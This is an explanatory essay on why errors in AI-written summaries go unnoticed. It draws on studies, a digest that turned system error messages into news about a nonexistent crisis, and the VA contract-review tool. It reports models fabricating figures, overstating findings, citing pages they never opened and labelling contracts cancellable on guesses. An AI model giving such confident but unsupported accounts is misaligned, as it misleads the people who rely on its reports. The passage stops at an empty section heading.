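# Why errors in AI summaries are hard to see when engineers do not know the data

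## What counts as an error in an AI summary, and what does a reader need in order to see it?

AI summarisation uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, to write a short account of long material. Companies, hospitals and public agencies use it on contracts, interviews, support tickets, clinical notes and database query results. The documents, records or tables that a summary describes are its source. Many people who read a summary have not read its source, which is usually why they wanted a summary. The engineers who build and test the tool may have the source, but often they have never done the work that produced it, so they can approve an error that a nurse or a claims handler would notice in seconds. Whether a person notices an error depends on the kind of error and on what that person knows.

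### How a model writes a summary

A summarising tool combines an instruction and the source into one text and passes it to the model. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the software adds one of the likely ones to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. Both the source and the patterns the model learned in training affect every step, but nothing in this procedure checks whether a finished sentence appears in the source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) attributes false output to this mechanism, in which the model predicts a likely next word and has no awareness of accuracy that could stop a wrong one.

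Developers can add a checking step, and it helps a little. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had five models draft a summary, reread the source alongside the draft, and correct any mistakes and gaps. Human-written summaries beat the models' ordinary output on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons, and beat the corrected drafts in 64%.

### Faithfulness

A claim in a summary is faithful when a careful reader could find it in the source or readily infer it. For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues hired linguists, attorneys and doctors to mark unfaithful sentences in AI summaries and classify the errors. An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the source. An extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain, which may be false, true, or out of date, like the name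 of a former president. The models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, are old by now, but one pattern matters for anyone working with unfamiliar data. News summaries contained more extrinsic errors, perhaps because the models had seen so much news in training, while errors in the medical and legal summaries were more often intrinsic. A misread clause in a bill still uses the bill's vocabulary, so a reader who is not a lawyer has little reason to question it.

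Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. When people write popular summaries of research papers, they add correct background that is absent from the paper, which a strict comparison with the paper counts as an error. In practice, more trouble comes from claims that match the source exactly but are false, because the source is wrong or because its fields do not mean what they appear to mean.

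### The kinds of error

Fabrication is a claim with no basis in the source. It is usually called hallucination, though some researchers also use that word for altered details. Liu and colleagues gave their own unpublished paper to five models and asked each for an abstract. Qwen3.5 wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was widest on one named test, at "0.08 to 0.13", but the paper contains no such figure for that test. Telling a model not to add material does not reliably prevent fabrication. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, told three models to use only the trial record when summarising clinical trials, and unsupported claims still scored worst of six categories, with a mean of 1.55 out of 3. That score comes from one annotator and 51 pairs of outputs.

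An altered detail is a real detail from the source that the summary has changed. Claude Opus 4.6's abstract of the same unpublished paper gave eight linguistic metrics where the paper has seven, and GPT-5.4's named the wrong model as the one closest to human writers. Liu and colleagues found eight errors across the five abstracts by checking each claim against a text they had written themselves. In a more serious example from hospital records, reported in Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a physician commented that the AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when a cardiology note had recorded it as severe.

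An omission leaves out something important. Another physician in that study complained that a summary failed to mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes listed it. The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and 46 comments concerned missing information while 5 concerned fabricated or wrong information. The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 with a small text limit, so the counts are a poor guide to current models. Kahl and colleagues worry about omissions because missing information is harder to detect, and that reason still applies, since the reader has no sentence to check. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar pattern in a Dutch hospital in 2025, where clinicians rated 292 pairs without knowing who wrote each summary. The AI versions equalled the physicians' on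 correctness but scored lower on completeness.

Tuning a summary tool to reduce omissions can increase fabrications, and reducing fabrications may increase omissions. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote the most and left out the least, but it also made the most unsupported or inaccurate claims. GPT-4.1-mini wrote less and left out more.

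Overgeneralisation stretches a claim past its evidence. If forty customers with one old phone model report crashes, a summary that reads "the app is crashing on mobile" has some basis but is misleading. This kind of error may be very common. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined AI search answers that cite videos, using LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of language models. One judge, GPT-5.2, classed 60 to 66% of the unsupported claims it found as overstated in scope or certainty. Two other judges classed most of their unsupported claims as "unverifiable" instead, typically precise dates or names that did not appear in the video, so the proportions depend a good deal on the judge.

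The last kind of error is a wrong scope or definition, where the tool gets the arithmetic right but uses the wrong records. For example, a tool asked for the number of active customers counts correctly, but the table includes the company's own test accounts. The count isn't invented or altered, and repeating it will give the same answer.

### What the reader has to know

Suppose a software company has a tool that turns 10,000 customer-support tickets into a weekly report for its managers. At the end of March, the report contains the sentence "Cancellation requests jumped in March, to 900 from 300 in February." But the support team moved to a new ticketing system that month and imported a backlog of 600 old cancellation requests, and the import gave them all March dates. Customers sent about 300 cancellation requests in March, as in any other month.

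A reader might use three separate things to check that sentence. The first is the source itself, here the tickets. The second is knowledge of the subject: how subscription businesses work and why customers leave. The third is knowledge of this dataset: what each field means, how the records got there, and what values are normal.

The engineer who built the tool can check the source tickets. She filters them for cancellations dated March, counts 900, opens a dozen, and finds that each is from a real customer asking to cancel. Her check doesn't reveal the error. One of the dozen might mention a Christmas invoice or a product the company no longer sells, but that would help only if she knew it was odd.

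Someone with years in the subscription business but no experience of this company would do somewhat better. A tripling in one month, with no price rise or outage, should look strange to them, and a good analyst would ask about it. But they might also think of innocent explanations, such as annual contracts renewing in March. Knowing the subject can lead them to suspect an error here, but isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

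A support coordinator would see the error at once if she remembered the import, or if she knew that the date field records when a ticket entered the system and that 300 tickets a month is normal. She wouldn't need to know how to program or open any tickets. Job titles are only a rough guide to who has this knowledge, because an engineer who had run the import would have it and a newly hired head of support would not.

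Readers need different combinations of source and knowledge to catch other errors. Anyone who checks the source can see that the eight metrics should have been seven. To recognise the missing transplant assessment, a reader needs both the source and enough medical knowledge to know that the assessment matters. What matters varies even among physicians, since, as Kahl and colleagues point out, emergency doctors and primary care doctors want different things from the same chart. Some misreadings are visible only to people who know a field's methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compares AI and expert answers about papers on microbes and cancer, the small model GPT-5 Nano misinterpreted specialised methods and then misjudged how strong the papers' evidence was. An engineer who doesn't know those methods could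 read the relevant page and still accept the misreading. The next section covers why such errors also read so smoothly.

### How often recent models get it wrong

In the broadest recent test, from June 2026, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarise five kinds of material. Four automatic checkers split every summary into single claims and compared each claim with the source. The scores below are averages over the four checkers and correspond roughly to the share of claims that the source supports.

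| Material | Human-written summaries | The five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84% | 77–79% |
| Research papers, for lay readers | 69% | 72–75% |
| Several news articles on one event | 82% | 74–76% |
| Recorded conference talks | 80% | 72–75% |
| EU legal texts in 24 languages | 85% | 78–80% |

The checkers found no support for between a fifth and a quarter of the models' claims, but the true share is almost certainly lower. The same checkers rejected 15 to 31% of the claims in human-written summaries, partly because people add true background and partly, presumably, because the checkers make mistakes. All four checkers ran on GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models being tested. The comparison with human writers is more reliable than the absolute numbers. On four of the five kinds of material, the models scored about six points below the human writers. When LLM judges rated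 summaries of research papers for faithfulness on a five-point scale, the gap between models and human writers grew from 0.26 points on the shortest third of the papers to 0.57 on the longest third.

Other 2026 measurements are far lower. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* found no fabrications or distortions in 75 answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both models omitted information. But zero in 75 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases of company filings, hospital records and behavioural data, and annotators looked for conclusions that the models could not have derived from what they had retrieved. The rate was 0.95% for GPT-5.2 and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The definition covers only factually correct conclusions, so these rates exclude wrong ones.

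Differences in reported error rates owe as much to definitions and graders as to models. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* reports that GPT-5.2 marked 12 to 19% of claims as unsupported, depending on the topic, while Gemini-3 Flash and Grok-4.1 Fast marked roughly 4 to 6%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% across medical summarisation studies. Newer models probably do better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, though the test used deliberately difficult chat questions rather than summaries.

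A checker that compares claims with the supplied records would find 900 cancellation tickets dated March and mark the summary's sentence about cancellations as supported. A summary can therefore get a perfect score on such a test and still contain an error of scope or definition.

### From claims to whole summaries

Even a small error rate per claim adds up over a whole summary. Suppose a weekly report makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of the reports therefore contain at least one error, which is about 17 a year, and nothing marks which reports those are. In general, if each of n claims has an error rate of p, the share of summaries with an error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 claims, raising accuracy to 99% per claim still leaves errors in about 18% of reports, and reducing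 that share to 2% requires 99.9% accuracy per claim.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. One misread date column can make five claims in the same report wrong, and errors that cluster this way affect fewer reports. With average accuracy still at 98%, the share of reports with an error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in the bad reports were wrong, or as high as 40%, if no two errors fell in the same report. Clustering also affects how many reports an expert would have to sample.

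Published figures for chat answers also show a higher error rate per response than per claim. According to the AI news site Aigazine, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 Thinking put incorrect claims at 0.8% and responses with at least one major error at 5.8%. For the older o3 model, OpenAI reported that 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22% of responses contained a major error. Those responses averaged about nine claims, so if errors were independent, roughly 70% of responses would contain at least one. The 22% counts only major errors, so the difference could arise because errors cluster in the same responses, because many of them are minor, or both.

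Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, tests whole summaries for consistency with their source articles. Its late-2025 test uses more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and an automatic detector checks each summary. The detector flagged 3.3% of summaries from Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, compared with more than 10% from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.6% from Gemini-3-pro. By this measure, the stronger, more expensive models did not produce more faithful summaries. However, Vectara's own researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that such detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

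## Why do wrong summaries look right to people who do not know the data?

A reader who has neither the source nor any knowledge of the data can still judge a summary by whether it reads well, is consistent, and fits what she knows about the world. These tests help somewhat with a human writer, because people who have skimmed or misunderstood a contract tend to write about it vaguely or contradict themselves. A language model produces wrong sentences by the same procedure as right ones, and many of the wrong ones pass all three tests.

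### Three tests that need no source

Fluency is probably the least useful of the three, since a model picks likely words whether or not the source supports them. When Liu and colleagues asked people to rate summaries without knowing who had written them, the raters scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above human writers for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but below them for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers linked bad grammar and choppy flow to human writers, and "lack of mistakes" to text they suspected an AI had written.

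Checking a summary for internal consistency catches some errors, such as a total that changes between two paragraphs. But a model bases each sentence on the ones before it, so its later explanations tend to agree with an earlier wrong figure. In the weekly ticket report, the model might follow the claim that cancellation requests tripled with the claim that cancellations drove the growth in total ticket volume. The second claim would match the totals, because they include the same 600 misdated tickets.

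The last test is whether the summary fits the reader's general expectations. A model learns from its training text which things usually go together, and readers learn much the same associations from reading and experience. When the source doesn't cover something, the model therefore often fills the gap with what the reader would have guessed. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked models to summarise what a set of documents said on a topic the documents never discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. Those models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the kind of error is still instructive. The researchers checked more than 700 statements by hand, and many of the bad ones were generic remarks that did little more than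 paraphrase the topic, so they would rarely contradict anything a reader knows.

### A system failure that read as news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an extreme case from its author's personal assistant program, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over chat. In the paper's central incident, a malformed character in scraped text cut short a request to the model and produced an error message. A logging mistake then saved the error messages where the next step was supposed to find its research notes. The model at that step had instructions to look for themes across the notes, and it wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). The program delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

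Wu calls this "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent text that fits the context but is false. This is a form of silent error, a wrong result that arrives in normal form with no failure message. Database tools produce silent errors too, usually as numbers. Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks and classed four of them as fabrications of this type. The program's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the incidents, with reactions such as "this digest looks shallow". Another of the fabrications announced the community release of a software version that existed only in the project's own change log. The project's owner could know at once that no release had happened, but an outsider would have read an ordinary product announcement.

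This evidence comes from one system. Wu designed it, runs it and classified its failures, and the AI model Claude co-wrote the incident reports and the paper. The collection leaves out failures the tests caught, because those never became silent, so the tests look worse than they would in a full count. It also leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

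### Which kinds of error are easiest to see

Fabrications and altered details are the most visible errors, since each puts a specific statement on the page that a reader can doubt. She is likely to doubt it only if it conflicts with something she knows. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial tools that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Two of the tools reported physical examinations after telephone calls, by recording what patients had said as a clinician's findings. A reader who knows the consultation took place by phone can see that this is impossible, but to anyone else the note looks normal, and arguably more complete than one without an examination.

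Overgeneralisation is harder to see because part of the claim is true. A suspicious reader who looks for support will find some.

An omission leaves no sentence to check, and it can even help a summary do better on the three tests. Dropping an awkward fact makes the text shorter, removes a possible contradiction, and brings the story closer to what people expect. Checking against the source doesn't necessarily reveal the omission, at least when a model does the checking. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and had LLM judges score them with access to the consultation transcript. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%.

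A similar gap appears in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where models reviewing draft answer keys for a vocabulary task were better at catching wrong entries than at restoring missing ones. Three versions of Qwen2.5 caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had planted. The two smaller versions recovered only 10 to 15% of the correct entries that had been deleted. The largest recovered 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already complete.

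People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A plausible reason is that physicians know what a note should contain and can notice when something is missing, whereas an engineer without medical training lacks that knowledge. Making the model judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helps somewhat. With this approach, it flagged 25 to 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the method, and wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of clean ones, so it still missed most omissions. *One note in three* (2026), the audit of the three commercial tools, concludes that finding such failures remains mainly a job for human reviewers.

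A wrong scope or definition is the hardest error to see. The sentence about 900 cancellation requests passes all three tests and also matches the tickets.

### Claims that grow broader

The best-known measurements of overgeneralisation come from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Two researchers coded whether each text limited its conclusions to the study or generalised them. A conclusion counted as generalised if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense instead of the past, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

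Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries. One original reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, beat a placebo in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary is easier to read than the original, and someone who doesn't know the field has no reason to wonder about the missing dose, duration and comparison.

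Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse in most of the models. When the researchers added an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose by a factor of 1.9. The table shows how many out of 100 medical abstracts, or their summaries, had a generalised conclusion.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
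| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The Claude models were the exception, as none differed significantly from the originals. Nobody has established why the instruction backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that idea. They also suspect that training on human ratings contributes to the general tendency, since raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones.

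In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts and *Journal Watch* are "deliberately narrow reference points". Journals make authors write abstracts cautiously, and readers want a summary to do some interpreting. Peters and Chin-Yee's study counts changing "participants reported lower anxiety" to "the intervention reduces anxiety" as an error, even if most scientists would draw that inference. The study therefore measures how broad the wording is and can't separate exaggeration from normal reasoning. Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with two newer models, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, though this was an informal test on a single text.

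The objection is reasonable for changes of tense, but weaker for the dulaglutide sentence, which left out the conditions a prescriber would need. The *Journal Watch* writers were summarizing too, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

A newer study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), avoids much of the problem by comparing claims with evidence instead of with an abstract's phrasing. It examined long reports that AI agents wrote from many documents. A claim counts as "smoothed" when some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. Other model calls gathered evidence for and against each claim, and then an LLM judge scored the claim from 1 to 5. For every system tested, at least 22% of claims scored 3 or above, which the researchers regard as materially misleading.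 The share was 25 to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

The agents often had not read what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on search results. Giving them the full documents, along with instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, cut the share of smoothed claims from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. The instructions alone helped a little.

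Broad claims also look sounder to people outside the field. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". On a five-point scale, biomedical researchers rated these sentences about half a point less generalisable than laypeople did, and psychologists about a third of a point less. Both groups also rated them less credible than laypeople did. Scientists from other fields, including engineering and technology, did not differ significantly from laypeople, but that group was small. ChatGPT-5 rated the sentences a full point more credible than laypeople did, which is a reason to be careful about relying on a model to question a summary.

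### What a reader's approval is worth

How this affects a finished report depends on the reader's catch rate, the share of the wrong claims she examines that she recognises as wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims and 5% are wrong. Two people each review every claim and mistakenly reject 2% of the true ones. One knows little about the data and catches 10% of the wrong claims, while the other knows the data well and catches 70%. These figures are illustrative.

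| | Catches 10% | Catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected | 5 | 35 |
| True claims rejected | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 45 | 15 |
| True claims accepted | 931 | 931 |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 4.6% | 1.6% |

If a share p of the claims in a summary are wrong, and a reader rejects a share c of the wrong claims and a share f of the true ones, the share of accepted claims that are wrong is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. When c equals f, this share is still p, the same as if she had accepted every claim.

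The first reader reviewed 1,000 claims and reduced the error rate from 5% to 4.6%. If the errors are independent, about 61% of reports with 20 accepted claims would still contain at least one error, compared with 27% after the second reader's review. The first reader has also approved the report, so the next person is likely to trust it more than an unreviewed draft.

Her objections are also a poor guide to what is wrong with the tool, because 19 of the 24 claims she rejected were true. The second reader rejected 54 claims, of which 35 were wrong.

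### Revising a prompt until the output reads well

Engineers usually build a summary tool by trying a prompt, reading some outputs, changing whatever looks bad and trying again. An engineer who doesn't know the data judges an output bad only when it fails one of the three tests. Suppose one prompt produces 50 wrong claims per 1,000, of which 20 read oddly, and another produces 60, of which 5 read oddly. She will prefer the second prompt and reasonably think it improved the tool, because she notices fewer errors even though there are more.

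A single edit can have the same effect. In an early version of the ticket report, the model might have written that cancellation requests rose to 900 and that several of them mentioned Christmas invoices. The engineer finds the invoices distracting and tells the model to leave out incidental details. The next version is better written, but it omits the invoices, which were the only clue that the tickets were misdated.

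Some researchers have built software to make people look at their data while they use a model to process it. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "gulf of comprehension" between users and their documents. There is too much text for users to read, and when a model reads it instead, it introduces mistakes that they find hard to keep track of. The paper also describes two other gaps. Users often can't say exactly what they want until they have explored the data, and a model may still fail on some documents even when their instructions are clear.

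DocWrangler lets a user write an instruction, such as "list the symptoms in this transcript", and try it on a small sample. The results appear in a table with one row per document, and a chart above each column shows its values or text lengths. The user can open the original document beside the output, see the exact prompt the model received, and attach notes to anything odd. A model then proposes a new prompt based on the notes. After each run, an LLM judge checks five outputs in the background and suggests splitting up tasks that seem too hard.

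The paper illustrates this with an analyst who asks a model to rate each patient's "discomfort" during a medical visit. The analyst wants to know how at ease patients were with the doctor, but the model rates their physical symptoms instead. Any one of these ratings would seem reasonable alone, though a chart of all of them looks wrong because almost every rating is medium or high.

The researchers analysed more than 1,500 runs of a public version of the tool and watched ten volunteers use it while thinking aloud in one-hour sessions. Six worked on medical transcripts, two on presidential debates and two on their own documents. All ten skipped reading the documents and went straight to writing instructions.

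They learned about their data afterwards, by looking at outputs. One asked the model whether each patient trusted the doctor, got "true" for every transcript, and switched to a five-point scale to bring out some differences. A volunteer with a medical background noticed "muscle aches" listed as a symptom, although only the doctor had mentioned them, in a question. Searching the transcript for those words would have seemed to confirm the output. A data scientist noticed a drug dose of 200g that should have been 200mg. The model had copied the error from the transcript. People may not need medical training to notice that 200g is a strange dose, but a believable wrong dose would have been harder to notice without it.

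The study describes well how people look at outputs, but it didn't measure how many errors the volunteers caught. All ten were comfortable with technology and had used language models before, and the sessions were short. Some volunteers added a field in which the model explained its reasoning, which made it easier to check outputs against what they had meant. But the model also writes the explanation, so a reader who doesn't open the document can only apply the same three tests to it.

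In the public version, people used the prompt-improvement feature 150 times, and in more than half of those cases they had written no notes. Many were turning a vague request into a detailed one, which can produce a much better prompt but adds nothing the user has noticed about the data. One of the ten volunteers considered having a model check the outputs automatically, then realised that writing the criteria would mean reading many outputs first, and doing so again after every change to the prompt.

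## What went wrong when an engineer new to the agency used AI to review veterans' contracts?

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), used a language model to decide which contracts the department could do without. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk. President Trump had given federal agencies 30 days in February to review their contracts. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays companies for services ranging from nursing to internet access. ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom, obtained Lavingia's code and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. Most of the public evidence about the tool comes from that investigation.

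### A tool written in two days

Lavingia had been a programmer and entrepreneur for nearly 15 years but had no formal training in AI and had never worked in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. By his count the VA had 90,000 contracts (the VA's own figure is 76,000), too many to review by hand in the time allowed.

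The program sent each contract to a model twice. The model first extracted basic facts, such as the contract number, supplier, description and total value, and wrote "Not found" for anything missing. It then classified the contract as "munchable" (Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel) or not. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica equates this to about 2,500 words, though 10,000 characters of ordinary English is usually under 2,000 words. The models were older, general-purpose ones from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use what the VA had already signed a contract for.

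Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, gives the wording of the prompt. Lavingia had the model rank contracts by their distance from the patient. Direct care, such as a bedside nurse, was safe, and so were necessary consultants whose work the VA couldn't bring in-house. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service the VA's own employees could easily take over. Those two rules affected the results most. The prompt also listed many exceptions, mostly audits and inspections, and many "soft services" to cut. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

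### The same value 1,100 times

The model put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica, the values were wrong because the model sometimes had an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount in it, and sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page. Neither reason fully explains why the same figure came up about 1,100 times. Many of the documents may have shared a standard passage containing that number, but this is a guess.

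Comparing the output with the document would not always have revealed the mistake, because an outdated contract contains the outdated value. A frequency table, which lists how often each value occurs in a column, would have revealed it, and any spreadsheet program can make one. Separately negotiated contracts rarely have identical values, so an amount that occurs 1,100 times looks wrong even to someone who has never seen a government contract.

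Adding up the contract values is another check that needs no expertise. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts come to $37.4 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes how much the VA commits to contracts each year. The figures below come from GAO's *VA Acquisitions* (2025) for fiscal 2024 and *Veterans Affairs* (2026) for fiscal 2025.

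| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1,100 contracts at $34 million | $37.4 billion |
| All VA contract obligations, fiscal 2024 | $67.2 billion |
| All VA contract obligations, fiscal 2025 | over $78 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 without the five contracts for care outside the VA | about $46 billion |

So about 1.4% of the VA's contracts would have been worth 56% of everything it committed to contracts in 2024. This comparison is rough because the GAO figures are for single years, while a contract's total value can cover several. If all 1,100 contracts ran for five years, they would cost $7.5 billion a year, or 11% of the 2024 total, which is high but not impossible. The total is therefore a good reason to look further, but the repeated value is stronger evidence of an error. Even the repetition could be legitimate, since the government sometimes hires several companies under one shared spending limit. Looking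 up ten of the contracts in USASpending, a public database of federal spending, would probably have settled the question in under an hour. The experts advised taking the values from a public database in the first place.

Two months later, a check on totals did expose bad contract values at the VA. In May 2025 the department sent Congress a list of 447 cancelled contracts. Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) that the values added up to $120.8 billion, or 28% of the VA's entire budget. One contract was listed at $44.8 billion, but its value in federal data was about $85 million. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) found that another, for recruiting and keeping nurses, was listed at $661 million, but its value in a federal database was no more than $6.5 million.

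There is no evidence that AI produced the numbers on that list. The VA's inspector general, its independent watchdog, published a review of the cancellations in September 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), the review attributed the inflated values to a dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who "were unfamiliar with contracting and acquisition terminology".

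### The pages the model never received

Anyone who read Lavingia's code could have learned from a comment that the model saw only the start of each contract. The effect on the results was harder to see, because that required knowing what VA contracts look like. According to ProPublica, their first few pages contain only sparse summary information.

In one case the model returned "not found" for every field and still classed the contract as munchable. The reason given in its output was that there was no evidence of essential medical work, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients and which are described in the contract as "critical safety devices". Lavingia could have found this error by filtering for munchable contracts with "not found" in all the other fields, then opening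 the documents.

When the opening pages contained enough for the model to give a plausible answer, its output didn't show that the rest of the text was missing. The prompt told the model to label diversity, equity and inclusion programmes "munchable", but the tool flagged very few contracts on those grounds. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages were very unlikely to mention such programmes. An engineer who didn't know how these contracts are laid out could easily have concluded that the VA had few such programmes. He could have compared the length of each file with the limit to count how many contracts the model had received in full. But he would have needed a contracting officer to tell him which of the later pages mattered.

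### What only the staff would know

Several contracts for internet service at VA offices were also on the munchable list. The model's explanation was that internet access is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that VA employees could probably provide it themselves. Most people know that a hospital system needs the internet and can't easily supply its own, so a non-specialist could have caught this error, but only by reading that row among more than 2,000.

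Lavingia could have caught some of the other errors by comparing the results with his own prompt. The prompt exempted "medical billing and coding compliance audits", yet the model flagged one contract whose services it described as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". It also flagged many other audit and compliance contracts, most of which he could have found by searching the list for "audit" and "compliance".

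Spotting other errors required knowledge of the VA. The tool flagged a contract for a core part of the agency's purchasing system. An outsider could think the contract was for ordinary office software, but a contracting officer who used the system would have objected at once.

The prompt contained errors that only hospital staff were likely to notice. Its list of soft services to cut included "healthcare technology management", which sounds like office work but is the profession's name for looking after medical equipment. The prompt also protected the "maintenance of critical medical equipment", so it gave opposite instructions about much the same work. The list of cuts also included "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services". These are the everyday tasks of a cancer registry, which keeps records of patients' cancers and treatment. ProPublica later reported that VA hospital staff had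 warned about cancelled registry contracts, and that DOGE had marked one "for immediate termination". It is unclear whether the tool had any part in that.

The hardest judgement was whether VA employees could do a contractor's work. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because they involved tasks that the prompt listed as easy to bring in-house. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies how governments use AI, told ProPublica that making this judgement takes a "very sophisticated understanding" of medical care, management and available staff. A reviewer could check by asking the hospital or office who would do the work if the contract ended. Often the answer would have been nobody, because the VA had a hiring freeze, as Lavingia acknowledged.

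In cases like the internet contracts, the model had applied its instructions reasonably well, since internet service is several steps removed from bedside care. The mistake was in the rule's definition, much like a definition of customers that includes test accounts. An LLM judge with the same prompt might therefore well have approved the answer.

Lavingia revised the prompt after looking at results. It lists three "clarifications based on past analysis errors", and each adds something for the model to flag: drug lifecycle management, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts. He thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found no correction for a contract that the model had wrongly flagged. The people giving feedback knew what they wanted to cut and would have noticed if it was missing from the list,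 but the staff who would have noticed a wrongly listed contract, such as one for a ceiling lift, don't appear to have had any say in the prompt.

### How much human review could catch

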